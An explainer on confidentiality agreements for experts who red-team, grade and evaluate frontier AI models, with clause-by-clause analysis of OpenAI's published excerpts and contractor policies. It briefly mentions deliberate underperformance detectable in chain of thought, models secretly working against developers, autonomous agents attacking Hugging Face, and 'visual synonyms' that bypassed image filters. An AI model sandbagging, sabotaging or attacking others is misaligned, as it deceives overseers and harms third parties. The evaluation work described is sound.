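# Nondisclosure agreements for experts who grade, red-team and evaluate frontier AI models

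## Who signs confidentiality agreements with AI developers, and why

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which the signer promises not to reveal certain information and, often, to use it only for the work the contract covers. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, usually ask outside specialists to sign one before giving them access to a model. These specialists include physicians who grade a chatbot's medical answers, biologists who check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and research organisations that test models before release. NDAs are also common in engineering and drug development, but they attract more attention in AI because much of what the public learns about the dangers of a new model comes from the developer or from people who have signed such an agreement.

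### The experts and what they see

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) divides the company's outside testing into independent evaluation, methodology review, and probing by subject-matter experts.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to test a model for a risky capability and draws its own conclusions. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged tests of long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. The testers received early checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in development) and some of OpenAI's own results. The biology and cybersecurity testers tried the model with and without its safety measures. Several testers could also read its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, which may show that it is underperforming on purpose. Evaluation organisations do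 most of this work. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, and SecureBio tests models' knowledge of virology.

A methodology reviewer checks the developer's experiments instead of running new ones. While preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could make the model dangerous through further training. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat that experiment, so over several weeks OpenAI showed outside reviewers its transcripts and training approach and asked for criticism. It changed the procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. Such a reviewer may barely use the model and still learn more about how the company works than someone who has spent a month prompting it.

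Subject-matter experts probe models directly and score them. OpenAI gave a panel a "helpful-only" version of its models, trained to answer any request, however harmful. The panelists devised their own biological scenarios from start to finish, then rated how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

Red-teamers try to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can find and fix the fault. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's campaigns going back to the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. OpenAI picks people to suit the model. It gave priority to the natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and to misinformation and bias for DALL-E 3. Red-teamers may get a description of the model's known weaknesses and existing safeguards, and they write up what they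 find, usually as prompts and responses with a rating of the risk. Some DALL-E red-teamers found that "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones, got past the defences against sexual images. Until the developer fixes a fault like that, the red-teamer knows a working way to bypass the product's safeguards.

OpenAI's division covers only testing and leaves out annotation, which probably occupies many more specialists. Expert annotators, often working through a contractor company, write, grade or correct the material developers use to train or test a model. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe firms that contract with lawyers, PhD holders and medical doctors to grade model answers. One such firm, Mercor, places tens of thousands of experts in part-time work for OpenAI, Anthropic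 and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026).

The news site The Information described one question that asked experts to compare laboratory methods for studying variants in the stretches of DNA that regulate genes, and to recommend how to test thousands of these variants for under $50,000. At least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering questions like this, spending about two hours on each, and OpenAI used the answers to improve its models. People doing this work may see nothing of the model itself, but a few hundred such questions reveal what the developer thinks its model does badly, which a competitor would like to know.

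Embedded assessors see the most. They are staff of an evaluation organisation who work temporarily inside a developer, with access to its internal systems. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, makes the case for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It points out that external evaluations often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release. It argues that such tests could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

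Developers use the term "embedding" differently. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company began giving a METR team this kind of access in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

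OpenAI's version is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week placement with access to a handful of models, at least one of them for internal use only, as well as selected alignment tests and many transcripts. Transluce states that this is not comparable to "employee-level" access, and OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not cleared in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

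It can also be hard to tell an assessor from a contractor. Goodfire will publish some findings but will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

### How an NDA works

An NDA binds the people or organisations that sign it. A freelance red-teamer signs personally. An annotator who works through a contractor company may owe confidentiality to the contractor, the developer, or both. An evaluation organisation that signs is responsible for its staff's compliance and has to bind them to confidentiality through their employment terms and its own rules.

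METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of sensitivity and gives each non-public model an animal codename, which staff use even when everyone in the room knows the developer's name. Only the researchers on an evaluation can read the model's output. METR also warns staff against confirming that they do not have access to something, because listeners can infer by elimination what they do have access to.

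The contract defines what is confidential. The definition may cover only a list of marked documents, or everything the expert learns on the job, including the expert's own findings and the contract itself. It normally excludes information that is already public or that the signer already knew, so a cardiologist can still use her existing medical knowledge. The promise may last for a fixed number of years or indefinitely. In OpenAI's published excerpts, it lasts two years for most information and, for a trade secret, as long as the information remains a trade secret.

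If the signer breaks the agreement, the developer can sue for damages to cover its loss. The loss from a leak is hard to measure, and money does not make the information secret again, so a developer may prefer to ask for an injunction, a court order against further disclosure. Anyone who defies that order risks punishment for contempt of court. Many breaches would never reach court, because the developer or the contractor can end the arrangement and offer no more work without going to a judge or proving a loss. This is probably the more serious threat for someone paid by the hour, or for an evaluation organisation that needs access to the next model.

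Readers often confuse NDAs with other restrictions that can appear in the same document. Suppose a physician has graded an unreleased model's advice on drug doses. A broad NDA would bar her from telling a journalist that the model got children's doses wrong. A non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, would make it unsafe for her to complain even about the public chatbot, although she would be revealing no secret. A non-compete, a promise not to work for rivals for a time, would keep her from grading for another developer during that period even if she disclosed nothing. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, makes most non-competes void. However, the part of an NDA that limits what the signer does with the information, called a use restriction, can still partly achieve the same result.

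Trade secret law protects information that has value because it is secret, provided that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This protection does not depend on a contract, so a person who steals a company's training code can be liable without having signed anything. But asking outsiders to sign NDAs is one of the usual reasonable steps, and a developer that showed its training methods to visitors without one could weaken its claim to protection. This gives company lawyers a reason to insist on signatures even for small jobs. NDAs also cover a lot of information that might never qualify as a trade secret, such as an annotator's instructions for a routine task.

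### The developers' reasons

Developers say these agreements protect commercial interests and public safety, and make it possible to give outsiders access. Anthropic touches on all three reasons in its October 2026 announcement. It says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would be useful to malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them report evidence and conclusions.

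METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and found that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. The published report was redacted, and the UK House of Commons business committee asked to see the missing passages. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying they were highly commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". The concern about accelerating others is a safety argument as well as a business one, since Anthropic's chief executive has publicly called on companies to "pace the frontier". White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off.

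Outside reviewers sometimes agree with a developer's redactions. In a March 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) counted five redactions, four labelled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR had a minor objection to the labelling and a reservation about one passage, but it thought that disclosure in all five cases would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to public understanding of the risk.

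Fairness among the experts is another concern. Ahmad and colleagues note that red-teamers often have research or business interests of their own, and that early access to a model can give them an unfair lead. A ban on disclosure does little about this, but a use restriction addresses it.

The public-safety reason for confidentiality is clearest for red-teamers. A jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, works for criminals as well as for testers, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing one before it is widely known can speed up misuse. Expert probing carries the same danger, since a biologist who has run scenarios on a helpful-only model may have a record of what dangerous help looks like. Secrecy for this purpose can be temporary. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI asks outside assessors to give it time to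 fix the problems they find before they publish.

In 2025, OpenAI explained the agreements mainly as a way to share non-public information with assessors. This makes sense for a METR researcher reading internal records, who would otherwise see none of that information. It explains an annotator's NDA much less well, because the annotator gets no deep access in return. Some agreements have broad terms, and whether any of these reasons justifies them depends on how the terms are drafted.

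### What the terms can limit later

An NDA often starts to matter months after an expert signs it, when she wants to use what she learned, perhaps in an interview or a journal article. Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. METR asks its staff to keep particular facts confidential and, except in official communication, to avoid sweeping comparisons, such as saying that no laboratory has anything close to a given capability. That remark sounds like opinion, but it may reveal confidential information if the speaker has inside access.

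An expert may want to disclose confidential material to an authority, or an authority may ask her for it. The committee chairman, Byrne (2026), replied to Anthropic's refusal on the day it was dated. He granted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that it could still be shown to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December. If he had written to METR instead of Anthropic, METR's staff would have had to check what their agreement with Anthropic allowed. That question could easily arise, because METR also works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

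An evaluator may also want to work on another company's models. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all competitors, and Mercor's experts serve several of the same firms. A red-teamer who discovers a new kind of attack on one developer's model will naturally want to try it on the next. If her first contract restricts use as well as disclosure, she may break it by trying the attack there, even if she never tells anyone where the idea came from.

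## Reading the agreement before signing

Testers rarely see a developer's agreement until the developer asks them to sign it. The main public exception is an appendix to OpenAI's November 2025 post on external testing, which contains three "illustrative excerpts" from its agreements with outside assessors. The publication clause, headed "Research Publications", governs what testers may publish. The confidentiality clause, headed "Confidential Information", defines what they must keep secret. The exceptions clause, which has no heading, lists when the duty of secrecy does not apply.

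The passages appear to come from at least two different contracts. The publication and confidentiality clauses call the tester "Supplier", while the exceptions clause uses "Receiving Party" and "Researcher" and protects "Proprietary Information". The exceptions clause also begins by lifting "the foregoing", which refers to a duty of secrecy that OpenAI did not publish. The terms may also be out of date, because OpenAI has since made separate arrangements with embedded assessors such as Transluce.

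The excerpts are also a small part of what a tester agrees to. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* apply to anyone who provides the company with goods, services or software, and they form part of that supplier's agreement. OpenAI's *Supplier DPA*, a data processing agreement, has its own secrecy rule for OpenAI's data and its own exception for disclosures a court requires. The confidentiality clause, as printed, has no exception for court orders. A tester almost certainly doesn't have to defy a judge, though someone who read only that clause might think so. A protection missing from an excerpt may well be elsewhere in the contract.

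### What counts as confidential

The confidentiality clause covers any "information, materials or knowledge" about OpenAI that a tester receives or has access to during the work, including the company's finances, customers and programming techniques. OpenAI does not have to mark anything as secret, and the clause covers even remarks that a tester overhears in the company's office.

The clause also covers "Supplier Work Product". OpenAI did not print its definition, but the term normally means anything the signer produces for the job, such as prompts, scores, notes and reports. This is the part most likely to surprise an academic. A virologist may see her judgement that a model gave wrong advice about growing a virus as her own professional opinion, but once she records it for the project, it is OpenAI's confidential information.

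The terms of the agreement are also confidential. Read literally, this stops a tester from showing her contract to a colleague who is deciding whether to sign a similar one. She can discuss the published excerpts, because the clause excludes information that becomes public through no fault of hers, but not the rest. The duty starts when she signs, so she can show the draft to a lawyer or her university's research office before then. She should first check that the developer did not send the draft under an earlier NDA.

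The clause also excludes information that the tester properly received from someone else, and anything she can show she already had. If she brings twenty questions about virus handling to the project, she needs a dated file to show that she wrote them beforehand. The exceptions clause also excludes information developed independently by people with no access to OpenAI's secrets. This might help a university if a separate laboratory reaches the same result, but it doesn't help someone working alone, because she has had access herself.

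A signer also promises to take reasonable steps to keep the information safe. For a professor working alone, this might mean little more than an encrypted laptop and some care with notes. The *Supplier Security Measures* are meant for companies and require written policies, at least one review a year and suitably qualified senior staff in charge of security. An individual bound by them should ask which parts OpenAI expects her to meet in practice.

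### The ban on other uses

The confidentiality clause bars the tester from using confidential information "in any way, commercially or otherwise" except to perform services for OpenAI. Her work product is itself confidential, so she could break the clause just by basing a grant application on her own findings.

The publication clause gives some of this back by letting the tester use her work product for research, academic publication, science and education, as long as the use is not commercial. The clause covers both the case where she "retains" this right and the case where OpenAI "licenses back" the right to her. In the second case, OpenAI owns what she produced, and she may use it only as the licence permits.

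The excerpt does not define "commercial". A journal article is presumably noncommercial and a benchmark sold by the tester's start-up is presumably commercial, but a paid talk or a textbook chapter could be either. Anyone who earns money from her expertise should ask what the term covers before signing.

Documents other than NDAs can also restrict an expert's other work. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* bar staff on a subcontractor's staffing plan from providing similar services to another AI lab at the same time without OpenAI's written approval. The rule is for firms that supply staff and may never apply to an independent red-teamer, but an annotator who works through such a firm could be subject to it without having seen it.

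### Approval, and what makes a model non-public

Under the publication clause, the tester also must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without the company's advance written permission, and she must submit her work for written approval before "any publication or disclosure". That phrase seems to include a preprint, a conference poster or a draft that she emails to a co-author who has not signed. The approval requirement applies to results from both released and unreleased models.

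In the post, OpenAI says the review is meant to protect confidentiality and check factual accuracy. It lists three reports that came out after such a review: METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on the model o1, and one on GPT-5 by the security company Irregular. So OpenAI does approve publications, including some from organisations that look for problems. The list doesn't show how often OpenAI refuses or how much it changes, and the public would rarely hear about a paper it turned down. The printed clause sets no deadline for a reply and does not limit the reasons for refusing. If the full contract doesn't limit those reasons either, a tester who is relying on the two given in the post should ask OpenAI to write them into the contract.

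Confidential information in the publication clause includes non-public models, their outputs and any work product from using them. OpenAI defines a non-public model as one it has not released to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date. A tester may therefore be able to publish a result by waiting a few weeks, if OpenAI releases the model in that time.

The definition also covers "versions and snapshots". Testers often work on early checkpoints, which a developer may train further before release, and results from those checkpoints stay confidential even after a model with the same name becomes public. The same applies to the helpful-only versions that OpenAI gave its panel of biologists. GPT-5 has been public since 2025, but under this definition, what a biologist learned from an unreleased helpful-only version of it would still be confidential. Those results may matter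 most for judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Limited releases are another problem, because a model that OpenAI made available only to selected organisations would probably still count as non-public under OpenAI's own definition, however many engineers were using it. Anthropic released its cybersecurity model Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026, to organisations including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple (Reuters, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, 2026).

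### The two-year limit and trade secrets

The two-year period in the exceptions clause runs separately for each piece of information, starting on the day it was disclosed. If a tester received a briefing in February and saw a document in May, the briefing stops being confidential two years later in February, and the document three months after that.

The two-year limit is less clear for the tester's own findings, since nobody disclosed them to her. OpenAI arguably disclosed the model's outputs when it gave her access, so the two years would run from the day she saw them. OpenAI could reply that it never disclosed her analysis, so the limit does not apply to it. The answer depends partly on the duty of secrecy, which OpenAI left out of the appendix. A signer can avoid the dispute by having the contract state an end date.

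The two-year limit does not apply to trade secrets, and the excerpt neither lists them nor requires OpenAI to identify them in advance. Model weights and unpublished training methods are strong candidates. A tester's finding that an unreleased model was bad at virology is harder to classify. OpenAI could argue that competitors would like to know where its models fail. The tester could answer that a two-year-old weakness in an abandoned checkpoint has little value to competitors because the industry replaces its best models every few months. I expect the tester's argument to be stronger in most cases, but she would risk a lawsuit by relying on it.

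Even after the two years end, the clause does not grant "any right or license". A former tester could describe what a document contained, but she would not gain permission to reproduce it if OpenAI owns the copyright.

### Disclosure required by law

The exceptions clause lets the signer make disclosures "required by law or court order" if she makes diligent efforts to limit what she discloses and to obtain confidential treatment or a protective order (a court order restricting who can see the material). She also has to let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. In practice she would have to tell the company and probably hire a lawyer, and the excerpt does not specify who would pay.

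An exception for disclosures "required" by law covers a response to a subpoena, but probably not a voluntary report to a regulator. Whistleblower laws can still protect some reports regardless of the contract's terms.

A legal demand may come with an order not to tell the company about it. Under the *Supplier DPA*'s rules on processing data, a supplier does not have to notify OpenAI if the law forbids it. The printed exceptions clause has no such wording. A signer should ask for it there too, because otherwise her contract could require her to involve OpenAI when the order forbids it.

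### A virologist's paper

Suppose a virologist signs on 1 February 2027 and receives a briefing from OpenAI that day. From 8 to 19 February she tests two checkpoints of a new model. OpenAI releases checkpoint A, unchanged, on 1 April, and never releases checkpoint B. She wants to post a non-commercial paper comparing them on 1 June. The table shows her position under each of the three clauses on its own. A real contract would contain other terms, which might change the answers.

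| Clause | Checkpoint A on 1 June 2027 | Checkpoint B on 1 June 2027 | Still closed at the end of February 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication clause | She may publish with written approval | Closed unless OpenAI permits disclosure and approves the paper | B; results from A still need approval |
| Confidentiality clause | Closed without OpenAI's consent | Closed without OpenAI's consent | Results from both |
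| Exceptions clause | She may publish without approval | Closed unless OpenAI approves | Trade secrets only, if the two years cover her findings |

Under the publication clause, checkpoint A counts as a public model on 1 June because it was released two months earlier. Had she planned to publish on 15 March, her results from A would have been under the same restriction as those from B. Checkpoint B stays non-public until OpenAI releases it, and the excerpt sets no end date. If OpenAI released B in 2028, she could then ask for approval to publish those results, as she can for A.

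The confidentiality clause still covers her scores after A is released, because the release makes only the model public. She can, however, open an ordinary account after 1 April and question A like anyone else. It would be safest to use only questions she can prove she wrote before 1 February. OpenAI might still object that she chose those questions because of what she saw in the February tests, which would be a use of confidential information. The clause as printed has no time limit, so her obligations don't change in 2029.

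The exceptions clause is the most generous. It lets her use information in a non-commercial research publication if OpenAI approved it or if it came from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. She therefore does not need approval for A under this clause, although she does under the publication clause, if the checkpoint she tested in February is the version OpenAI released in April. She may have no way of knowing this unless OpenAI confirms it.

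The two-year restrictions then end on different dates. She may disclose the briefing after 1 February 2029. If the two years cover her test results, she may disclose those from 8 February a week later and those from the last day after 19 February. On 1 February 2029 she could not yet publish anything about B, but by the end of the month she could publish everything except trade secrets.

In 2027, the agreement would most affect her comparison of A and B. Without approval to discuss B, she would have to leave it out of the paper, and even mentioning that she had tested a second checkpoint would reveal something OpenAI had not made public. Readers would see her results for A without knowing that she had anything to compare them with.

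If one contract contained all three clauses, she could not safely rely on the exceptions clause alone. The confidentiality clause makes all her work product confidential, and the publication clause forbids her to disclose confidential information, so under a strict reading she could never use her right to publish without permission. Courts tend to avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless, and they often treat a specific permission as an exception to a general ban. She would have a decent argument, but it would be more sensible to send OpenAI the paper in April and ask for written approval that names both checkpoints.

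### Comparable wording elsewhere

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published the wording of their agreements with testers. This includes the contract behind Anthropic's announcement that METR will publish its own risk assessments.

Few of these agreements are public, partly because of clauses that make the terms secret. If other developers use a clause like OpenAI's, a tester who posted her agreement online to help other experts would break it. Only the developer could then publish the wording safely, and it has little reason to. Companies seldom publish their contracts with suppliers even without such clauses. The clauses also weaken experts' bargaining position, because someone who has never seen another tester's agreement cannot know whether a term is normal.

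The closest published text from another developer is Anthropic's agreement with its customers. An older version defined confidential information as anything a party identifies as confidential or the other party would reasonably understand to be confidential. It counted the customer's content as the customer's confidential information, whereas OpenAI's confidentiality clause counts the tester's work as OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also allow disclosure under a court or administrative order, but the recipient must notify the other side unless the law expressly prohibits it. These terms apply to people who buy access to released models, and Anthropic may well ask more of someone who tests an unreleased one.

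Anthropic's arrangements for Claude Mythos Preview resemble a testing agreement, because selected organisations were using the unreleased model to look for security flaws. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that there was never a specific NDA for the programme. The partners had asked for confidentiality protections, and Anthropic built them into the agreements they signed. In May 2026 it loosened those terms so that partners could warn others who might have the same vulnerabilities. An expert who looks only for a document with "NDA" in its title could easily miss terms like these.

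Public bodies disclose more. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has put online its *Short Form Contract for the Supply of Goods and/or Services* with Gray Swan, a company that red-teams AI models, with the names, dates and price removed. The contract is for work on model safeguards and offensive cyber capabilities. Its confidentiality duties bind both parties and cover information that one gives the other and that the recipient knows, or ought to realise, is confidential. Gray Swan's own findings are not automatically confidential, because DSIT did not provide them, whereas a tester's findings are under OpenAI's confidentiality clause.

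Gray Swan is still not free to publish, because DSIT owns any new intellectual property from the project and must consent in writing before Gray Swan publicises any part of the contract. But DSIT licenses Gray Swan to exploit that new property commercially, which OpenAI's publication clause would not allow.

The DSIT contract also has exceptions that OpenAI's excerpts do not show. Gray Swan may share confidential information, on a confidential basis, with its professional advisers and for regulatory purposes. It may also disclose information to the Serious Fraud Office if it has reasonable grounds to suspect certain bribery offences. DSIT may share information more widely than Gray Swan, including with other government bodies and, on request, with Parliament. The duty of secrecy continues after the contract ends, with no equivalent of OpenAI's two-year limit.

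Two terms outside the confidentiality clause could matter just as much to a signer. DSIT can end the contract at once if the supplier embarrasses it or diminishes public trust in it, which could discourage even criticism that reveals no secrets. The contract also caps each side's total liability at 125 per cent of the charges, with a few exceptions, including a separate £1 million limit for certain data-protection failures. A similar cap would help a freelance expert, who might otherwise owe far more than her fee for a leak.

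The comparison has limits because DSIT was paying for research, not for a test of its own product. A finding that a company's model was unsafe would harm DSIT much less than it would harm the developer. But the contract shows that a government can publish its secrecy terms while withholding sensitive details. Contracts Finder (2024), the UK government's procurement site, even lists the price of another project, in which Turing Innovations Limited received £107,166.82 for red-teaming with human experts between February and May 2024.

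Public bodies can also set strict terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a consortium of organisations that work on measuring and testing AI, with groups on annotation and on chemical and biological security. According to its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST sent existing members an amended agreement in 2026 that limits what they may say publicly about the consortium to one fixed paragraph. Members may also repost NIST's announcements, and they must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. An organisation that joined in 2024 could therefore face tighter limits on speech if it signed the amendment.

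### Questions to settle before signing

The answers should go into the contract itself. DSIT's contract replaces all earlier statements, written or oral, and many commercial contracts have a similar term. If the developer's contract has one, a reassuring email from a project manager may not bind the developer once the expert has signed.

1. Which other documents form part of the agreement, and can I read all of them first?
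2. Are my own findings confidential, and who owns them? Which questions and methods am I bringing with me, and can we list them with their dates?
3. May I show the signed agreement to a lawyer, my employer or a journal that asks about conflicts of interest?
4. Who will confirm in writing whether the exact version I tested has been released?
5. How long does the developer have to approve a publication, on what grounds can it refuse, and what happens if it does not reply?
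6. On what date does secrecy end for what I was told and for what I found, and will the developer identify any trade secrets in advance?
7. What may I tell a court, a regulator or a parliamentary committee, and do I have to warn the developer even when the law forbids it?
8. Does any other term limit my work for competitors or my freedom to criticise the company?
9. How much could I owe if I break the agreement by mistake?

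## What individual annotators and red-teamers can say in public

An annotator who works through a contractor company must follow its rules on what she can say in public. She can usually say that she trains AI models and name the company that pays her, but she can't name the developer, describe a particular task or show anyone her work. Red-teamers who work directly for a developer at least know who their client is, and the developer sometimes publishes their findings, but they may be bound to secrecy indefinitely.

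### How secrecy reaches the expert

Suppose OpenAI hires a contractor to find physicians who will grade a chatbot's medical answers. Under OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures*, the contractor must have the physicians sign a confidentiality agreement as a condition of the work, or make sure they already owe duties consistent with the contractor's own. This applies to employees, freelancers and subcontractors. If the contractor brings in another firm with access to OpenAI's data, it must also require that firm, in writing, to maintain security safeguards at least as strict.

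The physician's agreement is with the contractor, so the contractor is most likely to take action against her. OpenAI could probably sue her only if the agreement gave it that right or if she leaked a trade secret. She is unlikely to know exactly what the contractor promised OpenAI. The contractor may not know which details OpenAI cares about, and it could lose OpenAI as a client if she leaks something, so it has good reason to forbid almost all disclosure.

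Several companies can come between the developer and the expert. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes how this works at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies people to rate the output of Google's AI products. GlobalLogic employs some of these raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. A rater may therefore work on a Google product under GlobalLogic's instructions while a third company pays her.

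Developers say little about these arrangements either. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which human annotation services they had used, according to Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published by the Dutch research organisation SOMO. SOMO used public sources to identify at least 30 companies supplying this work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon also recommends annotation vendors to its cloud customers and says in its promotional material that it checks whether the vendors' employees sign NDAs. Silva found no indication that Amazon checks their working conditions.

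Annotation companies have a commercial reason to hide client names, because a contractor that serves several rivals has to convince each of them that it can keep a secret. In June 2025, Meta announced that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, one of the largest annotation companies, which also worked for Google. Google soon cut ties with Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about its strategy and data. A month later, Scale let go of 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. An annotator who said she was writing genomics questions for Google would reveal far less than a part-owner could learn.

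### What the contractor companies allow

Most of the signed agreements are private. Mercor's contractors sign terms of work and a Confidential Information and Inventions Assignment Agreement, which they can still download after a contract ends. Mercor has not put the second document on its public site, but its *Social Media and Internet Use Policies* set out what contractors may say about the work. Scale AI publishes similar rules in Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, which also apply to Remotasks and Scale AI's other platforms. Surge AI, Turing and Handshake do not appear to have published comparable rules.

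| Question | Mercor | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Can she name the client? | No | No |
| Can she describe the work? | Yes, in general terms, but nothing specific to a client | Not outside approved project channels |
| Can she keep or show samples? | She can't post completed tasks or reuse the work elsewhere | She can't keep copies, records or logs outside the platform |
| Can she list the work on a CV? | Yes, as a contract role with Mercor | No specific rule, but she must call herself an independent contractor |
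| Can she review the company online? | Yes | No specific rule |

Mercor's examples of acceptable LinkedIn descriptions include writing coding problems that models could not solve and documenting the correct solutions. By the same standard, a cardiologist could probably write that she prepared and corrected clinical cases for training language models. She could not say that she did it for OpenAI, or that the model kept confusing two heart drugs.

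A worker for the staffing firm Digitive told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that NDAs hurt workers' résumés because they can't give details of what they did. This probably matters less to a senior physician than to a young biologist who has spent a year on annotation and has little else to list for that time. But the physician may have trouble disclosing conflicts of interest. If she reviews ChatGPT for a medical journal, the editor will want to know whether OpenAI has paid her, and she can't answer that by naming only Mercor. Mercor tells contractors to contact its support staff when they are unsure what they can share, so she should ask for written permission to name the client to the editor.

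Outlier's rules are stricter. Read literally, they prevent a contributor from telling her husband which project she worked on that day. They also bar contributors from sharing project information with one another. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* (2023) already contained almost the same restrictions. Scale has since added a ban on sharing information between its own platforms, and it now requires contributors to respect confidentiality instead of asking them to. If a contributor breaks the rules, Scale can take her off tasks or disable her account.

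The ban on keeping records can also hurt a contributor who has a complaint. One former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the platform suspended their account for three months over an unspecified breach of the guidelines and answered questions with what looked like a template. A contributor in that position who had obeyed the ban would have no copy of the work to use in their defense.

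Outsiders also can't check what a worker says about a model without samples of its output, which raters usually can't publish. An anonymous rater employed by Cynet, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, told the same researchers that a model had recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that some psychiatric drugs cause. The rater called the advice "completely false". But in 2013 the American Academy of Neurology rated a ginkgo extract as probably helpful for the condition, so the model may have exaggerated a real finding, and readers would need to see its answer to tell.

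Smaller firms use similar terms. Claru's *Annotator Master Services Agreement* requires annotators to take "appropriate technical and organizational measures" to protect confidential information, a phrase from data-protection rules for companies.

Contracting companies can also change their rules after someone signs up. An older copy of Mercor's *Terms of service* let the company change the terms at any time without prior notice and treated continued use of the platform as acceptance, so anyone planning to give an interview should check the current rules as well as the agreement she signed. The same document required workers to hold all "discussions about compensation" through Mercor's platform. This clause was probably meant to stop workers from negotiating directly with clients, which the document's next sentence bans, but a worker could easily think it also barred her from comparing rates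 with a colleague.

Mercor's *Contract Lawyer*, a job advertisement for lawyers to write and review sample contracts, states that the work won't involve confidential information from any employer, client or institution. This probably means that lawyers shouldn't bring in documents from their own practice, but a lawyer could reasonably ask why she can't describe work that involves nothing confidential. The answer would depend on the agreement she signed, not on the advertisement.

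### Red-teamers and early testers

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur whose company Waymark was an early OpenAI customer, has given the most detailed public account of a red-teamer losing access to a model. He first used GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release, and asked to join the red team. He told the full story in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The written version is Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, and 80,000 Hours broadcast a long podcast excerpt the following month.

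Labenz tested the model for two months, by his estimate 80 hours a week. The early version answered any request, and very simple tricks defeated a later version that OpenAI had labelled safer. He asked staff whether OpenAI had set conditions for releasing the model and whether it had a plan for controlling more powerful ones. They said they couldn't tell him. When he said he felt he had to tell someone more senior, they neither encouraged him nor told him not to.

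He then described the model to a few friends in AI safety research, who put him in touch with an OpenAI board member who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it. Meanwhile, another red-teamer told OpenAI what Labenz was doing. The red-team staff called him and said they were ending his participation because they had heard he was talking to people outside the company. The board member later wrote to him that they had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions" and would take the matter up internally.

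The public knows OpenAI's side only from Labenz's account. The company had a reasonable case, because confidentiality terms exist to stop red-teamers from describing unreleased models to outsiders. Labenz thinks the colleague who reported him worried that news of such a capable system would speed up the race to build more. In his defence, he says he took his concern to the people who governed the company and didn't go to the media. Telling a board member is hard to see as a leak, but his conversations with friends are harder to defend. He mentions losing access but no threat of a lawsuit.

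Labenz later warned OpenAI that it could radicalise some people by showing them alarming behaviour and telling them nothing about its plans. The company replied that it had learned a lot and would do some things differently.

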